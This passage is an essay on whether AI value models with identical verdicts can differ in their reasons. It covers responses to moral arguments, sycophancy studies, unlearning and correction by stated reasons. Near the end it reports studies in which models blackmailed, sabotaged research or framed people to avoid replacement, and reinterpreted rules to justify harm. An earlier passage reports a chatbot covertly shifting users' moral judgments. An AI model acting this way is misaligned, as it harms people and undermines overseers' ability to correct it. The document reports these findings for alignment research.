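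Some tests could even favour the false report. The method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards explanations that mention the factors that influence a model's output and leave out those that don't. In the choice between (9, 6) and (5, 5), Ann's 9 could be any number above 5 without changing the verdict. A test that varied her amount within that range would show no influence, so it would score the true report, which says the model added Ann's 9 to Bob's 6, lower than the false one, which mentions only Bob.

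To find out which report is true, someone has to examine the calculation. An engineer could fix the total-minus-gap model's internal value for the gap at zero, and the model would then rank (20, 5) above (5, 5), by 25 to 10. The worst-off model has no such value. With a large language model, an engineer would first have to find out whether anything inside it represents the gap.

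## Responding to a moral argument

Bob may believe the charity's explanation and still think its decision was wrong. If the model takes text as well as numbers, he can argue with it. Suppose his argument is added to the model's input, alongside the options, for that conversation only, and nobody retrains the model.

A moral argument works by supporting or attacking a premise, so its effect on a view depends on which premises the view rests on. Two vegetarians may refuse the same dishes, one because farming makes animals suffer and the other because it uses too much land. Evidence that the animals on a certain farm don't suffer gives the first a reason to reconsider but is irrelevant to the second's view.

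### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection, from his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, challenges the premise that a gap between people is bad in itself. Suppose Ann has 12 units and Bob has 6, and a misfortune brings Ann down to 6. Anyone who accepts the premise has to say that the misfortune made things better in one way, because it closed the gap, although it harmed Ann and benefited nobody. Many people find this absurd and give up the premise.

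Neither example model favours levelling down, since both rank (12, 6) and (6, 6) equally. But the total-minus-gap model does so by counting the smaller gap as an improvement that makes up for Ann's loss, which is what Parfit objects to.

Neither formula takes an argument as input. Suppose, then, that each model has an interface that reads arguments, and that a model accepts an argument by dropping any part of its formula that relies on the premise under attack. A total-minus-gap model that accepts Parfit's objection drops the gap and ranks by total alone. It previously ranked (6, 6) above (12, 1), by 12 to 2, but now ranks (12, 1) higher, by 13 to 12. The worst-off model has no term for the gap, so its formula doesn't change and it still ranks (6, 6) higher, by 6 to 1.

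Other arguments would pose a problem for the worst-off model instead. Ann might say that her gains should count even when she is the better-off person. The total-minus-gap model already counts them in the total, but the worst-off model would need a new formula to count them.

Someone can also argue against a verdict that both models share. Ann could object that (12, 6) must be better than (6, 6), because in (6, 6) she loses 6 units and nobody gains. The worst-off model could meet this objection by breaking ties in favour of the distribution that gives the better-off person more. The total-minus-gap model could subtract only nine tenths of the gap, which gives (12, 6) a score of 12.6 against 12. After these repairs, the models disagree about (100, 5) and (6, 6). The worst-off model still ranks (6, 6) higher, while the total-minus-gap model ranks (100, 5) higher, with a score of 105 − 85.5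 = 19.5 against 12. The models would still agree if the total-minus-gap model had broken ties by the total instead, so its concepts allow the disagreement but don't make it inevitable.

### What the deflationary reply concedes

A deflationist can reply that an argument is an input like any other. If Bob types in Parfit's objection and one model switches to (12, 1) while the other keeps (6, 6), the two models had verdict agreement but not full-input agreement.

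This is correct, but accepting it means accepting that two models can give the right verdict on every possible choice and still disagree after a single message from a user. Agreement in verdicts is therefore too weak a standard for a model that people will argue with. The concepts also help predict where the models will disagree. Someone who had read the formulas could have predicted which model's verdicts Parfit's objection would change, which was impossible from the verdicts alone.

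A deflationist might defend verdict agreement as enough for alignment by building models that take only the numbers as input, so that no argument could change their verdicts. If all the verdicts are right, this is an advantage, because any change would be for the worse. But the charity would have to know that the verdicts were right, and Ann could not win an appeal on principle, whatever she said.

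LaCroix (2024) goes further, arguing in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He thinks simple signals can align simple values, but agents with complex incentives need language, partly because it lets them state their goals as specifically as they like. His argument is about how agents come to share values, so it doesn't show that a model already in perfect agreement with people has to talk to them. It becomes relevant once people might change their minds.

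### Responding as a person would

Suppose the total-minus-gap model gets a new component that predicts how people would respond to any argument and overrides the formula when necessary. If people care only about the worse-off person, the component predicts that Parfit's objection won't change their minds, and the system keeps (6, 6). If Ann argues that she deserves more because she worked harder, the component predicts how people would respond to that. If its predictions were perfect, the system would respond to every argument as people do.

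Whether a system with full-input agreement would also grasp the arguments depends on what grasping means. In one sense, a person grasps Parfit's objection if she can say which views it threatens, apply it to a new example and spot a botched version of it. She does all of these things in response to questions, so the system can do them as well as she can.

In another sense, grasping an argument means changing a verdict because a premise has lost its support. The component changes its verdict because it predicts that people would change theirs. Similarly, a politician who follows the polls might vote as her constituents would after every debate, although no argument ever convinces her. We usually worry that such a politician will misread the polls or ignore her constituents when it suits her. If neither could happen, she would always vote as they wanted, but she would be lying if she told them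 that their arguments had persuaded her.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve moral competence for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current language models lack it in this strong sense. *Artificial Persons* (2026) is more optimistic about what AI could become, arguing that there is no conceptual bar to an AI system forming its judgments in light of moral norms, even if its mechanisms differ from a human's. It also suggests that if we can tell when a system *isn't* acting from a given reason, we can presumably tell when it is. If two systems agree on every input, evidence about the reasons each acts from would have to come from inside them.

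However, this component would probably bring human concepts into the system, like the one that supplied human reasons for the charity's verdicts. To predict how people would respond to arguments nobody has made yet, it would need to represent the premises their views rest on.

### Which human response to match

Parfit's objection to levelling down persuades some people. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, instead accepts that levelling down makes things better in one way, and denies that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A model can't respond to the objection in both ways.

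People often don't judge moral arguments on their merits. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoned persuasion without emotional resonance often fails to change moral positions, because intuition and feeling heavily influence them. If a developer chose the most common human response as the model's target, the model would also often have to keep the same verdict after a good argument. Its verdicts might also have to change with irrelevant surroundings. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics dispute the validity of such experiments.

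The response people would have after careful reflection is a more attractive target. But nobody can observe it directly, and two people who reflect carefully on levelling down may still disagree.

A model can also change the responses it is supposed to match. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control agent. The first chatbot shifted their judgments in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger during a two-week follow-up. The control agent had no such effect. The participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A model and its users could therefore come to agree on every case because the users' judgments had changed, and a measure of agreement wouldn't reveal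 this.

### Moral progress

A value model that matched most people's verdicts in a slave-owning society would have rated slavery as acceptable. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that if we represent values only as an ordering of preferences, the later rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift instead of progress. An ordering can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but it leaves out their reasons, such as that free speech helps people find the truth or that harmful speech threatens people's dignity. Without these reasons, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, and the groups have nothing to argue about.

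Edelman and colleagues want representations of values to include such reasons. One of their aims is to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They call these representations "thick models of value" and acknowledge that work on them is still mostly theoretical.

Some moral mistakes rest on false beliefs about facts. Suppose people approve of slavery because they wrongly believe that those they enslave can't run their own lives. One model might reproduce their verdicts from a list of who may own whom, and another from a principle about who can run their own life. The two would agree on the choices people actually describe to them. But "every possible choice" includes one in which the enslaved people are described as able to run their own lives, and the models would disagree about it. Agreement on every possible choice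 therefore rules out this kind of difference, but not the kind that Parfit's objection reveals, because accepting that objection means changing a principle while the facts stay the same.

Full-input agreement would let a model follow moral progress, but perhaps only at the pace of the people it matched. A model that responded to abolitionist arguments as most slave owners did would have rejected them, while one that responded as the abolitionists did could have helped make the case but would have disagreed with most people at the time. Taking part in moral progress sometimes requires being ahead of the majority, which a model can't do if it must match the majority on every input.

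"Right in every case" could mean that the model's verdicts match people's present ones, or that no good argument could overturn them. If they only match people's present verdicts, the model shares people's mistakes, and its concepts affect which arguments could correct it. If no good argument could overturn them, the model has no mistakes to correct. It could then contribute to moral progress just by giving its verdicts, although people would probably want reasons before giving up their own.

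### Verdicts steady enough to argue with

It is hard to tell whether an argument changed a model's verdict if the verdict also changes when nobody argues. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) proposes four structural conditions for moral competence that researchers can check from behaviour, mostly without deciding which verdicts are right. Verdict stability means that rewording a situation doesn't change the verdict. Monotonicity means that as one morally relevant quantity, such as the amount of harm, rises, the verdict may shift in one direction but not back. Decisiveness means that the model chooses the same way each time it is given the same situation. Pareto viability means that the model doesn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another one that the relevant authorities permit.

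Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three scripted scenarios. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site finds a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review before intervening. In another, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it for lack of money. In the third, an agent for a financial service must choose between answering a question about data policy and just linking to the policy. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and also made versions with extra information that settled the dilemma one way or the other. They ran 10,500 trials on each model.

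Each condition gets a score of at most 1. For decisiveness, if p is the share of trials in which a model takes the action in question, the score is the average over the levels of stakes of

1 − 4p(1 − p).

This is 0 for a model that acts half the time and 1 for a model that always acts or never does. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so a model that completely fails one condition scores 0 overall.

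Average scores across the three scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. A good score in one scenario did not reliably predict good scores in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial service. Most models did well on monotonicity, but paraphrasing alone changed one model's rate of taking the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change exceeded 50 points.

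Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot currently apply in a meaningful way to agents built on language models. Three scripted scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and most of the nine models have newer successors. Decisiveness is also a debatable requirement, because the dilemmas were designed to have two defensible options, and a person who tossed a coin between them wouldn't obviously be incompetent.

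The result about paraphrases is harder to dismiss, and it fits other findings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that retelling a personal conflict in the third person changed the verdict in 27.3% of cases, while adding a sentence in which the narrator claimed to be justified changed it in only 11.0%. If a change of pronouns can reverse a verdict, a reversal after an argument may result as much from the new wording as from the attack on the premise.

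The scores depend only on verdicts, but they reflect one kind of response to reasons in the versions where new information settles the dilemma. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict was still to disclose details after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

### Whether a justification survives scrutiny

Libert and colleagues present their conditions as a complement to the same three researchers' proposal to judge a model by how well it can defend its verdicts. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) first ask a model for a verdict on a dilemma. A second model identifies the type of argument the first one used, such as an argument from consequences, and prompts the first with the standard critical questions for that type. After the first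 model answers, two language models rate whether its claims are reasonable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

Someone using this method could ask the two example models different questions if each gave a true account of its reasons. If a model defended (6, 6) by mentioning the gap, they could ask why gaps are bad and raise Parfit's objection. If it mentioned only the worse-off person, they could ask why nobody else counts.

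The researchers tested nine models using 200 dilemmas. The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, but the other judge, GPT-5.4, rated it about as harshly. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. More often, a weak defence added qualifications to the claim under challenge. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish evasive qualifications from fair responses to a good question.

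A successful defence also does not show what produced the verdict. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could read, the final justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The models that defended their verdicts well here were also among those that gave unstable verdicts in the three scripted scenarios, so a model that defends its verdicts well can still fail to stick to them.

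### Arguments, pressure and repetition

A model that changes its verdict after an argument may be responding to the argument or only to someone's disagreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a shift towards the user's view sycophantic if the model gives up its independent judgment in doing so. A shift in response to new evidence may be appropriate.

With factual questions, researchers can separate the two because they know who is right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on others they had answered wrongly. If H is the share of cases in which a model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, its ability to discriminate is

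d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way 80% of the time to users who are right and 20% of the time to users who are wrong has a d′ of about 1.7. One that gives way 90% of the time to both has a d′ of 0, however open-minded it may look. Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made four of the seven worse at it.

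Moral questions rarely come with an answer key, so Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, used the labels of an existing ethics benchmark to decide which answers were right. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any reasons. On moral questions, the models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one and abandoned 37.1% of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On factual questions, the figures were 40.2% and 31.8%.

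Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure was applied, the models matched only 50.3% of the moral labels, about the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. If the labels have no connection with a model's own judgments, its "right" answers matched by chance, and there is no reason to expect it to defend them more firmly than its "wrong" ones. The older models in the study, such as GPT-4o, may be poor at moral judgment, or the questions may be faulty. In either case, the study applied pressure without giving reasons, so it can't show how a model responds to arguments.

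In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models place themselves on a seven-point scale between the two sides of 78 moral dilemmas. They then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for another position. On average, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one on the opposite side that was four or more points away.

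Wang and Koch checked whether arguments for distant positions were simply worse by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position. Adjusting for these ratings, along with length and emotional tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. So the models seem to respond to an argument's conclusion as well as its quality. This isn't always a fault, since someone who is sure that (12, 1) is much worse than (6, 6) can reasonably take that as evidence that an argument for (12, 1) contains a mistake.

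Other influences are harder to defend. Wang and Koch found that models gave more weight to a view when told it was their own earlier answer, and that more capable models resisted a majority but gave way to a unanimous group. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), users who only repeated themselves persuaded models in 15.0% of conversations, and those who added fallacies or emotional appeals succeeded slightly less often. But only five of the 200 test items were moral scenarios, so the study is weak evidence about moral argument.

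Models also differ greatly in how readily they change their verdicts when they debate each other. In one pairing in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2% of the dilemmas and its opponent on 0.6%. The opponent may have had better arguments, but the gap is so wide that it probably also tends to keep its verdicts regardless of the arguments.

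Being able to recognise a good argument doesn't seem to be enough for sound moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that it rated highly itself. Its ratings were fairly sound. When it consistently preferred one of two arguments from a separate set that people had scored, it chose the one with the higher score 78.5% of the time. Training also made its verdicts steadier. Swapping the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with whichever party told the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

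A better test would separate an argument's quality from its relevance to the model's view. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which is about models as legal decision tools, notes that research on persuading models has typically used one persuader instead of two competing sides. Researchers could give a model two arguments that people find equally persuasive, one attacking a premise its view relies on and the other attacking a premise it doesn't use. A total-minus-gap model that responds to arguments should change its ranking after Parfit's objection but not after an argument that the worst-off person has no special claim. A model that yields equally to both is probably responding to pressure.

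## Being corrected by stated reasons

An argument typed into a conversation affects only that conversation. A correction lasts longer because developers retrain or edit the model, and everyone who uses it afterwards gets the changed version.

The deflationist's dilemma covers only models that stay fixed. A table listing such a model's output for every input already includes its response to any argument. A correction replaces the table with a new one. Suppose models M and N have the same table, and C is a way of retraining or editing them. C(M) and C(N) can have different tables, because C changes the models' internal weights or formulas, which the old table doesn't record.

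Some corrections change only the table of verdicts. If the charity adds a filter that reverses the verdict on one listed choice, the worst-off model and the total-minus-gap model change in the same way. The models' verdicts can differ only when a correction works through their internal parts.

People may still need to correct or retrain a model whose verdicts are right in every case. They may later change their minds and want the model to follow. Developers also retrain models for unrelated reasons, such as teaching them to read applications in a new language, and want the right verdicts to survive.

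### A correction with nowhere to go

Suppose the people who run the charity think in terms of totals and gaps, and decide that they have been too hard on inequality. They issue a correction: give total welfare twice the weight. In the total-minus-gap model, an engineer changes one number, and the score becomes

2 × total − gap.

The distribution (20, 2) has a total of 22 and a gap of 18, so its score rises from 4 to 26. The score of (6, 6) rises from 12 to 24. The model used to rank (6, 6) higher and now ranks (20, 2) higher.

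The worst-off model gives the total no weight, so the correction, read literally, doubles zero. The model still ranks (6, 6) above (20, 2), by 6 to 2. A more helpful engineer might add the total to the worst-off score. This gives the verdict the charity wanted on (20, 2), but not the same verdicts everywhere.

| Distribution | Worst-off score | Total-minus-gap score | 2 × total − gap | Worst-off score plus total |
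|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 2) | 2 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| (20, 1) | 1 | 2 | 23 | 22 |

The corrected total-minus-gap model ranks (6, 6) above (20, 1), while the patched worst-off model ranks (20, 1) above (6, 6). The models had agreed on every choice until both engineers acted on the same sentence.

Other corrections are easier to make to the worst-off model. If the people at the charity thought about the better-off and worse-off person instead, they might ask for the better-off person's amount to count too, at a third of the weight. The worst-off model would then score each distribution by the smaller amount plus a third of the larger. That score is exactly a third of (2 × total − gap), so this correction leads to the same new ranking, but the total-minus-gap model has no obvious place for it. Either model can reach the new ranking, but each does so easily only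 if people state the correction in terms of the quantities it uses.

### Correcting by verdict alone

The charity could instead say only that (20, 2) should rank above (6, 6). Unlike the stated reason, this verdict doesn't settle how the model ranks (20, 1) against (6, 6). The total-minus-gap model satisfies the verdict with any weight on the total above 1.8. With a weight of 2, it ranks (6, 6) above (20, 1), by 24 to 23. With a weight of 10, it ranks (20, 1) higher, by 191 to 120.

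Verdicts alone may also fail to separate the two models. The worst-off model can't learn the new verdict by changing the weight on the smaller amount, because that multiplies both scores. Suppose we give it a spare weight, initially 0, on the larger amount. Suppose too that training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the lead of (20, 2) over (6, 6). The smaller amount is 4 lower in (20, 2) and the larger amount is 14 higher, so a step of size s changes the worst-off score to

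(1 − 4s) × smaller + 14s × larger.

The total is 10 higher in (20, 2) and the gap is 18 higher, so the same step changes the total-minus-gap score to

(1 + 10s) × total − (1 − 18s) × gap.

Since the total is the smaller amount plus the larger and the gap is the larger minus the smaller, this equals

(2 − 8s) × smaller + 28s × larger,

which is still exactly twice the worst-off score. The models continue to agree on every choice, and the same algebra works whichever two distributions the lesson compares.

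This result depends on the training rule. If every weight moves by the same amount, up or down, then a step of 0.25 makes the worst-off model rank (20, 2) first, by 6.5 to 6, while the total-minus-gap model still ranks (6, 6) first, by 15 to 14. So two models that give the same verdicts may or may not still agree after people correct them by verdict. If people correct them in words, the models diverge unless someone translates the correction.

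### What networks keep when their outputs match

In a trained neural network, nobody has labelled the weights "total" or "gap". But a proof by Braun and colleagues implies that the same problem can arise there. Their linear networks multiply an input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂. If Q is any matrix with an inverse, then

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so a network with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output for every input. The freedom inside is so great that the researchers could pick a solution whose internal activity, when plotted, formed the outline of an elephant. They also let the weights wander while the outputs stayed the same, and a decoder that they had trained to read the internal activity soon stopped working.

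Retraining can make such networks disagree. Suppose one network computes 2 × (3x + 3y) and another computes 1 × (6x + 6y), where x is Ann's welfare and y is Bob's. Both give 6x + 6y. Developers then decide that a unit for Ann should count for 7, and train both networks on examples in which only Ann gets anything. They use gradient descent, the standard method, which changes each weight in proportion to how much the change reduces the error. The second network learns nearly three times as fast at first, in the ratio 37 to 13. If training continues in small steps until both networks count a unit for Ann as 7, the first computes about 7x + 6.66y and the second about 7x + 6.97y. Training on Ann alone has also raised the value each network gives to Bob's welfare, by different amounts. As a result, the first network ranks 100 units for Ann above 103 for Bob, and the second does the reverse.

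Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They studied unlearning, which means removing something a model has learned, such as knowledge about weapons. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the outputs barely differed and, judging by them, the bilingual model seemed never to have learned Korean.

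Lee and colleagues then gave both models 500 steps of training on Korean. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle did. As a control, they also trained a network with random weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean at about the oracle's speed, so the copying didn't cause the faster learning. The same pattern appeared at every training speed they tried, and in a second experiment where the models had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

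The models matched only on samples of English and Korean text, so some other input might have distinguished them. Even so, the result suggests that if people correct a value model by training it to give new verdicts, the old way of judging may survive inside the model and come back after a little more training, perhaps done for an unrelated purpose.

The control also partly supports the deflationist. Training a fresh network to copy only the outputs removed the hidden difference. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method that trains a partly randomised copy of an unlearned model to match that model's outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute. Developers who distrust a model's internals can therefore keep its verdicts and replace the rest, if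 they have enough compute.

Even extensive shared training may not make such replacement unnecessary. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same examples of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. On a measure of internal difference where 0 means a perfect match, these pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps and showed no sign of fading.

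These networks didn't strictly match, because they gave different answers to about 3% of the images. The internal difference also had little practical effect when Mutlu froze each network and trained a new classifier on its internal activity, which is a rough test of how well the network can be taught something new. With 50 examples of each digit, the two classifiers in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on average. With 500, they differed by 0.09 points. A difference inside a network can be easy to measure and still hardly matter for what people want to teach it, particularly if they have plenty of examples.

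### Whether a correction reaches the right cases

People who correct a model by stating a reason want the correction to apply to cases they haven't mentioned. Suppose the charity wants to halve the penalty for inequality, and illustrates this with examples in which Ann is better off. One version of the total-minus-gap model multiplies the gap by a single weight. It learns the new weight and scores both (12, 4) and (4, 12) at 16 − 4 = 12. Another version has one weight for cases where Ann is ahead and a separate one for cases where Bob is. Before the correction, all the weights were 1, so the two versions gave the same score in every case. After the same training, the second version scores (12, 4) at 12 but (4, 12) at 16 − 8 = 8. Since (5, 5) scores 10, it now ranks the unequal split above (5, 5) when Ann gets more and below it when Bob does.

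Kumar and colleagues, who compared two networks that draw the same skull, suspect that standard training often produces models like the second version. They call this the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles what should be one idea in several disconnected places. It is entangled if ideas that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind. They compare this to messy software in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files, so fixing one copy leaves the others broken. The alternative, a *unified factored representation*, handles each regularity in one place and keeps independent ideas separate.

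They themselves ask the deflationist's question of why a network's internal representation should matter if the skull it draws looks right. They answer that the representation affects what the network can learn next. The evolved skull network seems to encode symmetry once and use it for both sides of the face, so a change to one side should carry over to the other.

It is hard to tell how fractured large language models are. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for counting things. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but they may have either a single procedure or just enough separate ones.

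Two members of the same group tested the hypothesis in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026). Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In the simplest experiment, networks computed |x|, the size of a number regardless of its sign, for inputs between −1 and 1. Lehman and Stanley built some networks by hand so that positive and negative inputs shared the same later steps, and produced others by ordinary training. They then retrained all the networks on only zero and positive inputs, changing the target function's slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. After 20 rounds, they measured how well each network still handled negative inputs, which the retraining had left out.

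The hand-built networks forgot much less, but only when the slope changed gradually, with at least five intermediate targets, and the new target fit the symmetry. They lost their advantage when Lehman and Stanley replaced the gentler slope with a saw-tooth wave.

They got similar results with pictures. They retrained networks to change one part of an image, such as opening the skull's mouth, and then to restore the original. After 30 rounds, the evolved skull network still drew the rest of the face well, while the conventionally trained one had visibly corrupted it. Both networks forgot badly in a control where they were retrained to paint an X on one side of the skull, a change that fits neither network's way of building the image.

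The evolved networks are unusual in other ways, so something other than their representation might have protected them from forgetting. Lehman and Stanley addressed this by adding a symmetry requirement to the ordinary training of networks that draw a butterfly. The requirement applied to activity inside the network during the first stage only, and it reduced later forgetting by 47%. Requiring the wrong symmetry, top to bottom, increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the internal organisation matters, and that it helps only when it suits what people teach the network next. Similarly, the weight on the total helps only if people correct the model by talking about the total.

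These networks are tiny, and the researchers could identify regularities in advance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied something closer to a language model. They trained 278 small networks, of the type used in language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the networks had to learn the geography from the statements. All 278 had the same design and data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Their final prediction errors were within 5% of each other.

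Each network then learned a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical network reached 89% accuracy on new examples of this type. On examples that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across networks. So although nearly all the networks learned the task for the type of example they were trained on, what they learned extended to mixed examples in some networks and hardly at all in others.

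Yang and Park then copied the internal representation of the cities from one of the best networks into two of the worst, and their accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they copied the better network's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, giving networks the true coordinates of each city raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates, which still gave each city a consistent label, had no effect, so the networks needed a correct map.

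The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of small language models that researchers have trained several times from different random starts. Here the new lesson required combining two facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying a representation from a strong version to a weak one raised the weak version's accuracy on new combinations to 40%. Keeping the weak version close to its own original representation instead resulted in 26% accuracy.

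This is the best available evidence that the concepts inside a network affect how far a correction spreads, but it doesn't show this for networks with identical outputs. Before copying, the good and bad networks agreed on the most likely next symbol 81% of the time, and copying the outputs raised this only to 83% or 84%. A closer copy might have transferred more. Yang and Park also couldn't identify which property of a representation makes it good, and none of their measurements reliably predicted which networks would be best. A developer who accepts that concepts matter may therefore still be unable to tell whether a model has the right ones.

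### Teaching the reason along with the verdict

All of these experiments taught the new lesson through examples. Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked at what happens when training includes reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small language model on different sets of invented documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences. One set said that the assistant valued affordable things, and the other said that it valued American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Preferring cream cheese to Brie fits both values, just as ranking (20, 2) above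 (6, 6) fits a weight of 2 or of 10. The stated reason determined how each copy extended the examples.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and could prevent this by causing harm. They wrote a document that gives guidance on self-preservation and explains the reasons for that guidance. Training on discussions of the document, followed by examples of good behaviour, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the discussions, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well without the discussions as with them.

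They also compared different ways of expanding the same five rules. One version explained the values behind each rule, and another of equal length divided each rule into many narrower ones. Both worked better than the bare rules. One of the two models reinterpreted its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, compared with 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. Explanations helped more here, but a deflationist can fairly point out that more detailed instructions also helped.

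Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, came closer to comparing correction by verdict with correction by reason. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right choice. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking about its values and ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%.

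The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which the user, not an AI system, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Leaving out this step raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though neither was about blackmail.

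These effects are large, but the reasons may not have caused them. The researchers got the better examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, which could have changed its tone and thoroughness as well as its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also studied their own company's models with tests that cover a limited range of misconduct.

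The researchers in both studies could tell that the reasons had an effect because the models behaved differently in situations outside their training examples. The studies are therefore about what reasons do in training, and they can't show how two models that already agree on every case differ. They are still relevant to how a developer would get a model whose verdicts are right in every case. A developer can never supply every verdict, so if reasons help a model extend the verdicts it has seen to new cases, they are useful even to someone who cares only about verdicts.

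### Giving a correction somewhere to act

Developers can also design a model so that it is clear where people can apply their corrections. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed *concept bottleneck models*, which first estimate the values of concepts that people have chosen and then compute an answer from those values alone. One of their models graded the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays by first estimating features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint.

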